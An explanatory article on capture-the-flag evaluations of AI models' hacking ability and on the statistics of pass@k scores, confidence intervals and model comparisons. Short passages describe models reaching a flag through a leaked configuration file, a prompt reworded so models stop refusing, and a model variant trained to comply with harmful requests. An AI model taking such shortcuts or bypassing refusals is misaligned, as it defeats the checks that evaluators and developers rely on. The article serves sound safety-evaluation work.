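# Pass@k scores on capture-the-flag evaluations of AI models, and whether they can be compared across harness versions

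## What does a capture-the-flag evaluation of an AI model measure?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are security exercises in which the solver must recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system or file. They were developed for competitions between human hackers, but AI developers, government institutes and university groups now also use them to test how well language models can find and exploit security flaws. Testers usually run each challenge several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Some report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Developers track these scores from one model to the next and can use them to help decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

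### The challenges

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release of a model in March 2026, the challenges fall into five categories:

- Web exploitation: the flag sits on a machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver has to attack that software over the network to get at it.
- Reverse engineering: the solver receives a program and has to work out from it the weakness that leads to the flag.
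- Binary and network exploitation, which hackers call "pwn": the solver has to find inputs that make a running program give up the flag.
- Cryptography: the flag arrives in encrypted form, or a remote system uses cryptography to guard it.
- Miscellaneous: everything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

Other collections use slightly different categories. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 40 challenges from four professional competitions, includes forensics as a sixth category.

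One of the 40 challenges involves a website with a login page. The solver can read the site's code, which accidentally exposes a username and password. The site also requires a one-time password, but the code that checks it has a bug and accepts an input of the wrong type. A solver who combines both flaws can log in and read the flag. The solver's copy of the code contains only a dummy flag, while the real one is on the server, so the attack has to work in practice.

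### One rollout from prompt to flag

A rollout is one complete, independent attempt by a model at one challenge. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs in enough detail to follow.

The rollout starts with a prompt, which states the goal ("capture the flag"), lists the files and gives the address of the server. The Stanford group also told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system for vulnerabilities, because with earlier wordings some models had refused the task on ethical grounds. The model works from inside a container, an isolated software environment, which in this case runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. Then a loop begins. At each step *t* three things happen:

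$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At each step, the model receives the memory *m*, which is the text of the rollout so far, and writes a response *r* containing an action *a*, usually a command such as one that prints a file. Software then runs the command, which produces an output *o* and may change the state *s* of the container and the server. The response and output go into the memory for the next step. In the Stanford setup, the memory held only the initial prompt and the last three responses with their outputs, so the model no longer received an earlier discovery unless it had copied it into its running notes.

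The loop ends when the model submits an answer. A program compares the answer with the stored flag and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. It also records a 1 if the flag appears in the output of a command. If the model has not found the flag after 15 steps, the rollout stops and counts as a failure.

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model prompts and tools, runs its commands, manages its memory and stops the attempt. OpenAI gives its models a Linux machine that has common hacking tools installed but no graphical display, and a harness that lets them call those tools or run other commands. Whoever builds a harness chooses how much memory to keep, what format to require and which tools to offer. A different choice can turn a failure into a success, so a CTF score measures the model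 and the harness together.

The 15-step limit is a budget, a cap on the turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money that one rollout may use. Budgets vary widely. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for OpenAI, allowed GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns per challenge on its own test suite. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but they rest on the assumption that a larger budget would hardly change the result. A rollout that runs out of budget one command before finding the flag scores zero, the same as one that made no progress.

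### What the flag check records

The automatic check makes the format convenient, because no expert has to grade the answers and two evaluators who look at the same submitted string will agree on whether it is correct. But the score doesn't show how the model got the string, or how close it came if it failed.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by splitting each challenge into intermediate questions, each with its own answer. OpenAI's o1-preview model answered 46.8% of those questions on average but then captured the flag in only 10% of the challenges. On the login challenge, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) named the wrong file when the evaluators asked where the password-checking bug was, but still went on to capture the flag.

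Models sometimes get the flag in a way nobody intended. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that models had discovered a Cybench flag that someone had left in a configuration file by mistake. CAISI also notes that many challenges from past competitions have write-ups online. A flag from either source earns full marks. A bug in a challenge can also stop a model from solving it, and AISI warns that the pass rate alone may then understate what the model can do. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell which of these has happened.

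### Why evaluators repeat attempts

The same model, with the same prompt and harness, may capture the flag in one rollout and miss it in the next. The main reason is that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two rollouts can therefore differ from the first command. On the login challenge, one might immediately open the file with the leaked password, while another spends several turns guessing at the server. Each output feeds into the next step, so a small early difference can grow into a large one. AISI describes rollouts in which further turns don't help because the model has already made a fatal error or is stuck on an unproductive approach.

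Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score, even in a small experiment. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one attempt at each of 40 challenges, it solved 5 (12.5%). When they allowed three attempts with the same harness and limits and counted the best, it solved 7 (17.5%). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 under either rule, so extra attempts do not always help.

Irregular's results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI reports, show a much wider gap. The model solved 5 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across the set was 11%. If each scenario counts equally in that average, the model succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at the five scenarios it could solve. An evaluator who had run each scenario once would have expected about one success. These scenarios are longer than ordinary CTF challenges, so the model presumably has a higher chance of going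 wrong somewhere, but the randomness is of the same kind.

One rollout per challenge is a poor guide to what a model can do, so serious evaluations use more. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI ran each of nine models ten times on 71 CTF challenges, for a total of 6,390 rollouts. OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per challenge for GPT-5.4 and reported pass@12. More rollouts reduce the noise but don't eliminate it. In its work on budgets, AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

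### How a score enters a risk decision

CTF scores are ordinarily used to track progress. Zhang and colleagues wanted Cybench to help policymakers, developers and researchers understand what models can do, and the flag format suits this because anyone can run the same challenges on later models. The scores matter more when a developer uses them to decide what precautions a model needs.

OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines a model as having High capability in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserves the next level, Critical, for models that, without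 human help, can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

No test can directly measure High capability, so OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and identified skills that each had required: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or stay hidden. It then chose a benchmark as a proxy for each skill. Professional-level CTF challenges test finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, tests consistency. The Cyber Range, a group of simulated networks that the model must work through, tests end-to-end operations. Each benchmark has a "canary" threshold, a score that serves as an early warning.

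GPT-5.4 met all of these thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out, so it treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. GPT-5.4 was the first of OpenAI's general-purpose models to get them.

The CTF score in this scheme works as a screen. A low score is reassuring, and a high one removes that reassurance without proving that the model is dangerous. A score that is too low is therefore a more serious error than one that is too high. If a tight token budget or a clumsy harness lowers the score, a dangerous model may pass as safe, whereas a score inflated by, say, a leaked flag leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that longer rollouts, other prompts or further training could bring out more ability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort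 to bring out a model's full ability. To show how much may depend on it, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to carry it over a threshold.

### What CTF challenges leave out

Even with perfect elicitation, a CTF score would cover only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI says CTF evaluations test "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". They do not measure whether a model can plan and coordinate a campaign, deceive people with false personas and phishing messages, disguise its behaviour, adapt when defenders respond, or cope with the messy data of real organisations. The other two benchmarks also have gaps (the Cyber Range, for instance, has no active defenders), so OpenAI regards excellent results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High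 capability.

"Isolated" needs some qualification. OpenAI's harder challenges require a solution that chains at least two exploitation steps and that nobody could copy from a textbook. Zhang and colleagues agree that a CTF challenge typically exercises a single skill, but they argue that carefully chosen ones are effective proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs involve vulnerabilities from real software. The point about pre-scripted paths is harder to answer, because somebody designed each challenge and put a weakness in it to be found. The Stanford group attached a working solution to every challenge to make sure it could be solved. An attacker facing a real system has no assurance that a solution exists, and must decide which of many leads is worth a week's work.

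Later results support this. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.4, that the model scored 96.7% on a new and harder set of 63 CTF challenges. OpenAI also tested Sol for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software. Sol found credible flaws but never built a complete working attack, and OpenAI kept its rating below Critical. OpenAI judged that the main obstacle was choosing which leads to pursue in depth and turning crashes into something an attacker could control. CTF challenges hardly test these skills.

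The problem here comes more from the ready-made path than from the flag. OpenAI's (2026) system card for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 CTF-style challenges. The model still has to recover a flag, though all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra captured 10 flags, while Sol, which had solved nearly all of the set of 63, captured one. The gap between Sol's two scores is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-scripted path, because the new targets may also be harder in other ways.

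## How is pass@k estimated from repeated rollouts, and how uncertain is the estimate?

If an evaluator knew the probability *p* that a model captures a flag in a single rollout, pass@k would follow at once. All *k* rollouts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of capturing the flag on each attempt has a 46% chance of capturing it at least once in 12 attempts. The true per-attempt success rate *p* is unknown, so an evaluator estimates pass@k for each challenge from the *c* successes in *n* rollouts, then averages the estimates over the challenges.

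### The estimator

The simplest method is to run exactly *k* rollouts and count the challenge as solved if any of them succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that this can give very noisy results. To test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, they generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and used all 200 to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

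Their method considers every group of *k* rollouts that one could pick from the *n* and calculates what share of those groups contains at least one success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups. A group without a success must come entirely from the *n* − *c* failed rollouts, so there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

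For example, with four rollouts, one success and *k* = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate is 0.5. If fewer than *k* rollouts failed, every group of *k* contains a success and the estimate is 1.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. This one is unbiased because any particular group of *k* rollouts, such as the first *k*, is a set of *k* independent attempts, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The estimator averages over all such groups, and its expected value is that same probability even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

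Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. Write *q* = 1 − *p* for the chance that a single rollout fails. The number of successes *c* follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of groups without a success is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{c}p^c q^{n-c}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = q^k\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{c}p^c q^{n-k-c} = q^k$$

The first step works because $\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k}$ and $\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$ both count the ways to pick two non-overlapping groups, of sizes *c* and *k*, from *n* rollouts. The last sum equals 1 because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with *n* − *k* trials.

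The proof requires independent rollouts with the same *p*. Evaluators get close to this by starting every rollout with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which used the estimator on three CTF collections with 12 rollouts per challenge, points out that real targets don't always allow fresh attempts. For instance, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, which affects the next attempt.

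The estimator also requires *n* to be at least *k*. No unbiased estimator based on *c* can avoid this limit, because the expected value of anything calculated from *c* is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree *k*. An evaluator with 16 rollouts therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@50 without further assumptions about the model.

### Two shortcuts that give the wrong answer

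It is tempting to estimate *p* by *c*/*n* and put the result into the formula for pass@k:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)^k$$

This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average. Chen and colleagues explain that it amounts to drawing *k* rollouts from the *n* with replacement, so the same rollout can be drawn more than once. Redrawing a failed rollout doesn't give the model another chance. The bias is also visible in the curve of pass@k against *p*, which rises steeply at low *p* and then flattens. Overestimating *p* therefore raises the result by less than underestimating *p* by the same amount lowers it.

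The bias can be large. For a challenge with a true success rate of 5%, the true pass@12 is 46%, but the plug-in estimate averages 36% with 16 rollouts and 43% with 60. An evaluator who used this formula and switched from 16 to 60 rollouts would see the score go up even though the model hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

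The other shortcut is to convert a model's average pass@1 over a whole benchmark into pass@k. This overestimates pass@k by more than the first shortcut underestimates it. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Twelve attempts would raise these to almost 100%, 89% and 6%, for an average of 65%. But the average pass@1 is 36%, and a model that succeeded 36% of the time on every problem would have a pass@12 above 99%. The actual average is lower because extra attempts add little on problems that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves. So readers can't convert between pass@1 in one publication and pass@12 in another without the results for each challenge.

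### Calculating it without huge numbers

The binomial coefficients grow quickly. For *n* = 200 and *k* = 100, the largest setting that Chen and colleagues used, the denominator has 59 digits. They avoid this by simplifying the fraction and multiplying it out term by term:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

Every factor lies between 0 and 1, provided the program first checks whether fewer than *k* rollouts failed and returns 1 if so. The product is the probability that *k* rollouts picked at random from the *n* include no successes. The picks miss a given success with probability 1 − *k*/*n*. If they do, they all lie among the other *n* − 1 rollouts and miss the next success with probability 1 − *k*/(*n* − 1), and so on for each remaining success.

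### Sixteen rollouts, twelve attempts

OpenAI runs 16 rollouts per CTF challenge and reports pass@12. If one rollout succeeds, the product in the estimator has a single factor, 1 − 12/16 = 0.25, so the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two succeed, the product is 0.25 × (1 − 12/15) = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.95.

| Successes in 16 rollouts | Unbiased pass@12 | Plug-in pass@12 | Any-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
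| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9995 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 0.99 or more | 1 |

With these settings the estimator can't return anything between 0 and 0.75. The challenge with a 5% success rate has a true pass@12 of 0.46, but no single evaluation can give that estimate. In 44% of evaluations all 16 rollouts fail and the estimate is 0. In 37% exactly one rollout succeeds and the estimate is 0.75, and in the remaining 19% it is 0.95 or higher. The estimates average 0.46 only over many evaluations or many similar challenges.

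The estimate for this challenge has a standard deviation of 0.41. Running only 12 rollouts and recording whether any succeeded would give a standard deviation of 0.50, so the four extra rollouts reduce it only modestly. Reducing it to 0.15 would take about 100 rollouts.

### What OpenAI means by "the best set of rollouts"

This assumes that OpenAI uses the unbiased estimator, but its published wording leaves some doubt. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) writes that it ran 16 rollouts for each exercise, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". The same words appear in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2 and came out eight months later. Neither card explains what "the best set of rollouts" means.

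The wording could be a loose description of the unbiased estimator. OpenAI knows the formula well, since the Codex paper was its own, and it would have little reason to run 16 rollouts and report pass@12 if it were using another method. It also introduces o3's results with the words "Given 12 attempts at each task", which describes pass@12 in its ordinary sense. An outside description of the o3 card by Wei and colleagues states that the pass@12 "is computed from 16 rollouts". But the word "best" doesn't fit the estimator, which gives every group of 12 equal weight.

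Taken literally, "the best set" could mean the 12 most successful of the 16 rollouts. That set contains a success whenever any of the 16 succeeded, so the score would be any-of-16 and the number 12 would not affect it. OpenAI does use an any-of-16 rule for its Cyber Range in the GPT-5.2 card, which describes 16 trials "where a pass denotes at least one success". OpenAI might have been expected to state that rule for the CTF challenges too if it applied there, so its absence is weak evidence against this reading.

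"Set" might also refer to a configuration. According to both cards, OpenAI tried different prompts and harnesses to bring out the models' abilities. For o3, it also trained special versions, including one that complies with harmful requests. OpenAI may have run 16 rollouts with each configuration and reported the highest score. It could still have used the unbiased estimator by applying it to each configuration before choosing which score to report.

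A hypothetical tier of 40 challenges shows how much the reading matters. Suppose the model always solves 18 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 12 in 5% of rollouts. Its true pass@12 is then 59%, which matches the score OpenAI reported for o3 on professional challenges. Where OpenAI compares configurations, suppose also that there are three, all equally good.

| Scoring method | Average score on the invented tier |
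|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 56% |
| Unbiased estimator | 59% |
| Best 12 of 16, equivalent to any-of-16 | 62% |
| Best of three configurations, chosen for the whole tier | about 62% |
| Best of three configurations, chosen for each challenge | 69% |

The any-of-16 reading can raise the expected score by at most 10.5 percentage points over the true pass@12. The difference for a challenge is (1 − *p*)^12 − (1 − *p*)^16, which is largest when *p* is about 7%. A tier would show the full difference only if every challenge in it had a *p* near that value.

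Choosing the best-scoring configuration can raise the score more, even when all the configurations are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The effect is small if OpenAI picks one configuration for the whole tier. If it picks the best one separately for each of the 40 challenges, it benefits from luck on each choice, and the score resembles what the model would get with far more than 16 rollouts. Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the gain comes from choosing a better one.

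Readers can't work out the method from the published scores. If a challenge counted as solved when any of 16 rollouts succeeded, every score would be a whole number of challenges divided by the number in the tier. Readers can't check for this because OpenAI rounds its scores to whole percentages and doesn't give the size of each tier, saying only that the full set has "over 100" challenges.

### Sampling noise and the choice of challenges

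The uncertainty in the 59% depends on what the figure is meant to describe. If it describes the model's performance on these particular 40 challenges, the only uncertainty is sampling noise, because another 16 rollouts per challenge could produce a different number of successes. In the invented tier, all the noise comes from the 12 hard challenges, and about 95% of repeat evaluations would score within 7 percentage points of 59%.

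If the score describes how well the model does on professional-level challenges in general, the 40 are themselves a sample, and another 40 would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions in this way, as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. For a score averaged over *M* challenges, the variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{M}$$

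Here *x* is the true score on a challenge, which varies between challenges, and σ² is the variance that sampling noise adds to the estimate for that challenge. More rollouts reduce σ² but do not change Var(*x*).

An evaluator doesn't have to measure the two parts separately to get an interval. The spread of the observed scores already contains both, so the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of *M*. Suppose an evaluation of the invented tier produces 18 challenges with 16 successes, two with two successes, five with one and 15 with none. The score is 59%, the standard deviation across challenges is 0.47, and the standard error is 0.47/√40, or 7.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 15 points, and so runs from roughly 44% to 74%. Treating 59% as a plain proportion of solved challenges gives almost the same width:

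$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times 0.41}{40}}\approx 0.15$$

The ±7-point interval is enough to judge whether a rerun of the same test would cross a fixed threshold. But OpenAI uses the challenges as a proxy for skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a claim about that skill requires the ±15-point interval. Even that interval may be too narrow, because CTF sets are curated rather than randomly sampled, and no formula can correct for a selection that leaves out important kinds of challenge.

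### Why OpenAI's bootstrap gives narrow intervals

OpenAI calculates its 95% intervals for pass@1 with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated experiments by resampling the data. For each challenge, the evaluator samples from the recorded results with replacement, drawing as many as there were attempts, and calculates a new score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores, and the interval is the middle 95%.

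OpenAI's version resamples the attempts at each challenge but keeps the set of challenges fixed, so it captures only sampling noise. On the invented evaluation above, where pass@1 is 46%, it gives an interval of about ±1 point. An interval that allows for the choice of challenges is about ±15 points. The first is correct for how much the score would vary if the same challenges were rerun, and the second for how much it would vary with a different set of similar challenges.

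The method also understates sampling noise when a challenge's rollouts all fail or all succeed. If all 16 fail, every resample consists of 16 failures and scores 0, so the challenge adds nothing to the width of the interval, as though the evaluator knew the model could never solve it. Yet a model with a 17% success rate would still fail all 16 rollouts on about one challenge in 20, and its true pass@12 would be 89%.

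OpenAI warns that the procedure can underestimate uncertainty on very small datasets and can make intervals too narrow when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. It repeats the warning in the GPT-5.2 card.

Both cards describe this procedure only for pass@1, although the CTF score is pass@12, and extending it would not be straightforward. On the same invented evaluation, resampling the rollouts and recalculating pass@12 gives an interval of about ±5 points, while the true sampling noise is ±7. The interval is too narrow because five of the 12 hard challenges happened to have no successes, so they add no variation to the resampled scores. Those scores also centre on 56% instead of 59%, because drawing rollouts with replacement reintroduces the bias of the plug-in estimate.

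Pass@12 can also be much noisier than pass@1 on the same rollouts. In this example, a single lucky success raises a challenge's pass@1 from 0 to 0.06 but its pass@12 from 0 to 0.75.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

The ±15 points rest on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, but forty results is not very many. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but the normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Resampling the questions with a bootstrap did not solve the problem.

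The normal interval fails when a model solves everything or nothing, because the estimated variance is then zero. A model that solved 40 of 40 challenges would get an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that avoid this problem. One is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, which gives 91% to 100% in this case.

Their other recommendation is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate θ before seeing any results, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *S* successes on *M* questions

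$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+M-S)$$

The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 40 out of 40, it runs from 91% to 99.9%. The choice of method matters less for scores near the middle of the scale. With 25 of 40 challenges solved, the Wilson interval is 47% to 76% and the normal interval is 47% to 78%.

These methods require each challenge to count as either solved or unsolved, so they fit any-of-16 directly but not the unbiased pass@12, which can also be 0.75 or 0.95. Applying the Bayesian formula to each challenge's 16 rollouts with the same flat prior, then calculating pass@12 from the result, gives estimates that are much too high. A challenge with no successes gets an expected pass@12 of 41%, and the score on the invented evaluation rises from 59% to 73%. The prior looks neutral for a single rollout because it treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely,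 but it implies an expected pass@12 of 92% before any testing, and 16 failures aren't enough to overcome that.

A better approach is to learn the prior from the benchmark. A beta-binomial model assumes that the challenges' success rates follow a beta distribution, and fits the shape of that distribution to the success counts from all the challenges together. If many challenges have no successes and very few have one or two, the fit implies that most of those with none are close to impossible for the AI model. If many challenges have one or two successes, some of those with none are probably the result of bad luck. Kazdan and colleagues (2026) fit such models to estimate pass@k. The method can also estimate pass@k for *k* larger than *n*, but only by relying on the assumed shape where there are few data. A beta distribution may describe a tier poorly if, for instance, most challenges are either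 easy or impossible and a small cluster is of intermediate difficulty.

### Challenges from the same source

Every interval so far treats the challenges as independent draws, but CTF challenges often come in batches from a few competitions. Cybench's 40 challenges, for example, come from four competitions. If a model does unusually well on one author's style or on topics common in one competition, it will tend to solve or fail the challenges in a batch together, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 unrelated ones.

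Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which many problems are variants of one template. When he drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of pass@1 was 2.7 points. When he drew ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. For pass@16 it rose from 2.3 to 5.7 points. The standard formula says that with *V* problems per source the standard deviation grows by roughly

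$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the maths templates. For software tasks grouped by the project they came from, it was only about 0.04.

If a tier of 40 consisted of ten challenges from each of four competitions, a ρ of 0.04 would widen the interval from ±15 to ±17 points, and a ρ of 0.74 would widen it to ±40. The ρ for CTF challenges is presumably closer to 0.04, since organisers try to avoid setting the same puzzle twice, but Qiu did not study them. He also found that the correction worked much better for pass@1 than for larger *k*. Even with the correction, nominal 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

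The evaluator can't reliably estimate the effect from a test that has only a handful of sources. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the simple ones. Qiu used a related method that resamples whole software projects, but when the tests came from just two projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on a wider range of sources.

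### Comparing two models on the same challenges

Suppose a newer model scores 69% on the invented tier, ten points more than the old one. An analyst who has only the two scores and their standard errors can square the standard errors, add them, and take the square root to get the standard error of the difference, about 10 points. The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from −10 to +30 points, so the newer model might be worse.

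But most of that uncertainty concerns how hard the 40 challenges are, and both models faced the same 40. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison. The analyst subtracts the old model's score from the new one's on each challenge and calculates the standard error of these differences. In terms of the true scores *x* of models A and B, this reduces the variance of the difference by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{M}$$

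The saving is large when the models find the same challenges easy and the same ones hard. If the scores of the two models are equally spread out and free of sampling noise, the variance falls by a fraction equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half for the values he assumes.)

In the invented tier, if the new model solves four challenges on which the old model scored zero and matches it on the rest, the paired interval for the improvement is about 1 to 19 points. If it instead gained seven challenges and lost three, the average improvement would be the same, but the interval would run from about −5 to +25. Each model's headline score is the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each challenge to tell the cases apart.

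Even the interval from 1 to 19 overstates the evidence, because it uses the normal approximation on only four differences. In an exact test, if each of the four changed challenges were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight, well above the usual 5% cutoff. A result with no losses would need six gains, an improvement of 15 points on this tier, to fall below that cutoff.

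Pairing doesn't remove sampling noise, which is independent for the two models. If an evaluator tested the same model twice on the invented tier, with 16 fresh rollouts per challenge each time, 95% of the differences between the two pass@12 scores would fall within about ±10 points.

A paired analysis needs both models' scores on every challenge. OpenAI gives average scores by tier in the o3 card, so an outside reader who compares them with another model's averages must use the wider unpaired interval.

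### More challenges or more rollouts?

On the invented tier, sampling noise makes up about a quarter of the total variance. The table gives the 95% interval for pass@12 when the evaluator doubles either the rollouts or the challenges, keeping the same mix of easy, hard and impossible challenges.

| Evaluation | As a measure of these challenges | As a measure of similar challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 40 challenges, 16 rollouts each | ±7.0 points | ±14.5 points |
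| 40 challenges, 32 rollouts each | ±4.7 points | ±13.5 points |
| 80 challenges, 16 rollouts each | ±5.0 points | ±10.3 points |

For a claim about similar challenges, doubling the rollouts reduces the margin of error by one point, while doubling the number of challenges reduces it by more than four. Even infinitely many rollouts on the original 40 challenges would leave a margin of about ±13 points. For a claim about the fixed set, extra rollouts reduce the margin slightly more than extra challenges do, and they don't require building another 40 challenges.

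Miller's general rule for pass@1 is that further attempts at each question stop being worthwhile once the sampling variance, divided by the number of attempts, is small compared with the variance between questions. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one attempt, four cut it by half, and 16 cut it by 62.5%. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many attempts are made.

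By this rule, an evaluator with a fixed number of rollouts gets a smaller standard error by spreading them over more challenges. Under the same assumption, 640 rollouts give a standard error of 4.8 points for pass@1 with 16 on each of 40 challenges, and 2.8 points with four on each of 160. Estimating pass@12 requires at least 12 rollouts per challenge, so 640 rollouts can cover at most 53 challenges.

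Rollouts matter more in a paired comparison, because differences in difficulty that both models share cancel out and sampling noise makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. For pass@1 on 40 challenges, with evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, one rollout per challenge would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 29 points. With 16 rollouts per challenge, the detectable difference would fall to 14 points. With 160 challenges and four rollouts each, it would be 9 points.

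Miller advises against trying to save rollouts by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always makes the same choice, so repeated attempts agree, but the noise this removes can reappear as larger differences between questions. In his example of a true-or-false test, a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it used to get right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This triples the variance between questions. A more basic problem for pass@12 is that 12 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

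## What does the choice of k change?

An evaluator who has run 16 rollouts per challenge can report pass@k for any k from 1 to 16. For the same rollouts, pass@16 can be more than double pass@1, and the choice of k can change which of two models scores higher.

### How retries turn a rare success into a high score

The table applies the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* to a single challenge.

| Success rate of one rollout | pass@5 | pass@12 | pass@100 |
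|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | over 99.9% |

When successes are rare, pass@k is a little under *k* times the single-rollout rate, so a 2% rate gives a pass@12 of 22%. At higher rates the curve flattens. A model that improves from 2% to 10% on a challenge gains 50 points of pass@12, while one that improves from 20% to 100% gains only 7. With a large *k*, the score mainly reflects whether the model can solve a challenge occasionally, rather than how reliably it does so.

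### Why the average pass@1 does not determine pass@k

The formula holds for one challenge at a time. Applying it to a benchmark's average pass@1 overestimates pass@k, as the Codex example showed, and the size of the error depends on how unevenly the successes are spread over the challenges. The error can be seen on CTF challenges in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which reports both pass@1 and pass@k for deep research, a web-browsing research agent launched in February 2025.

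| Tier | pass@1 | pass@12 | pass@12 if all challenges were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 70% | 98.5% |

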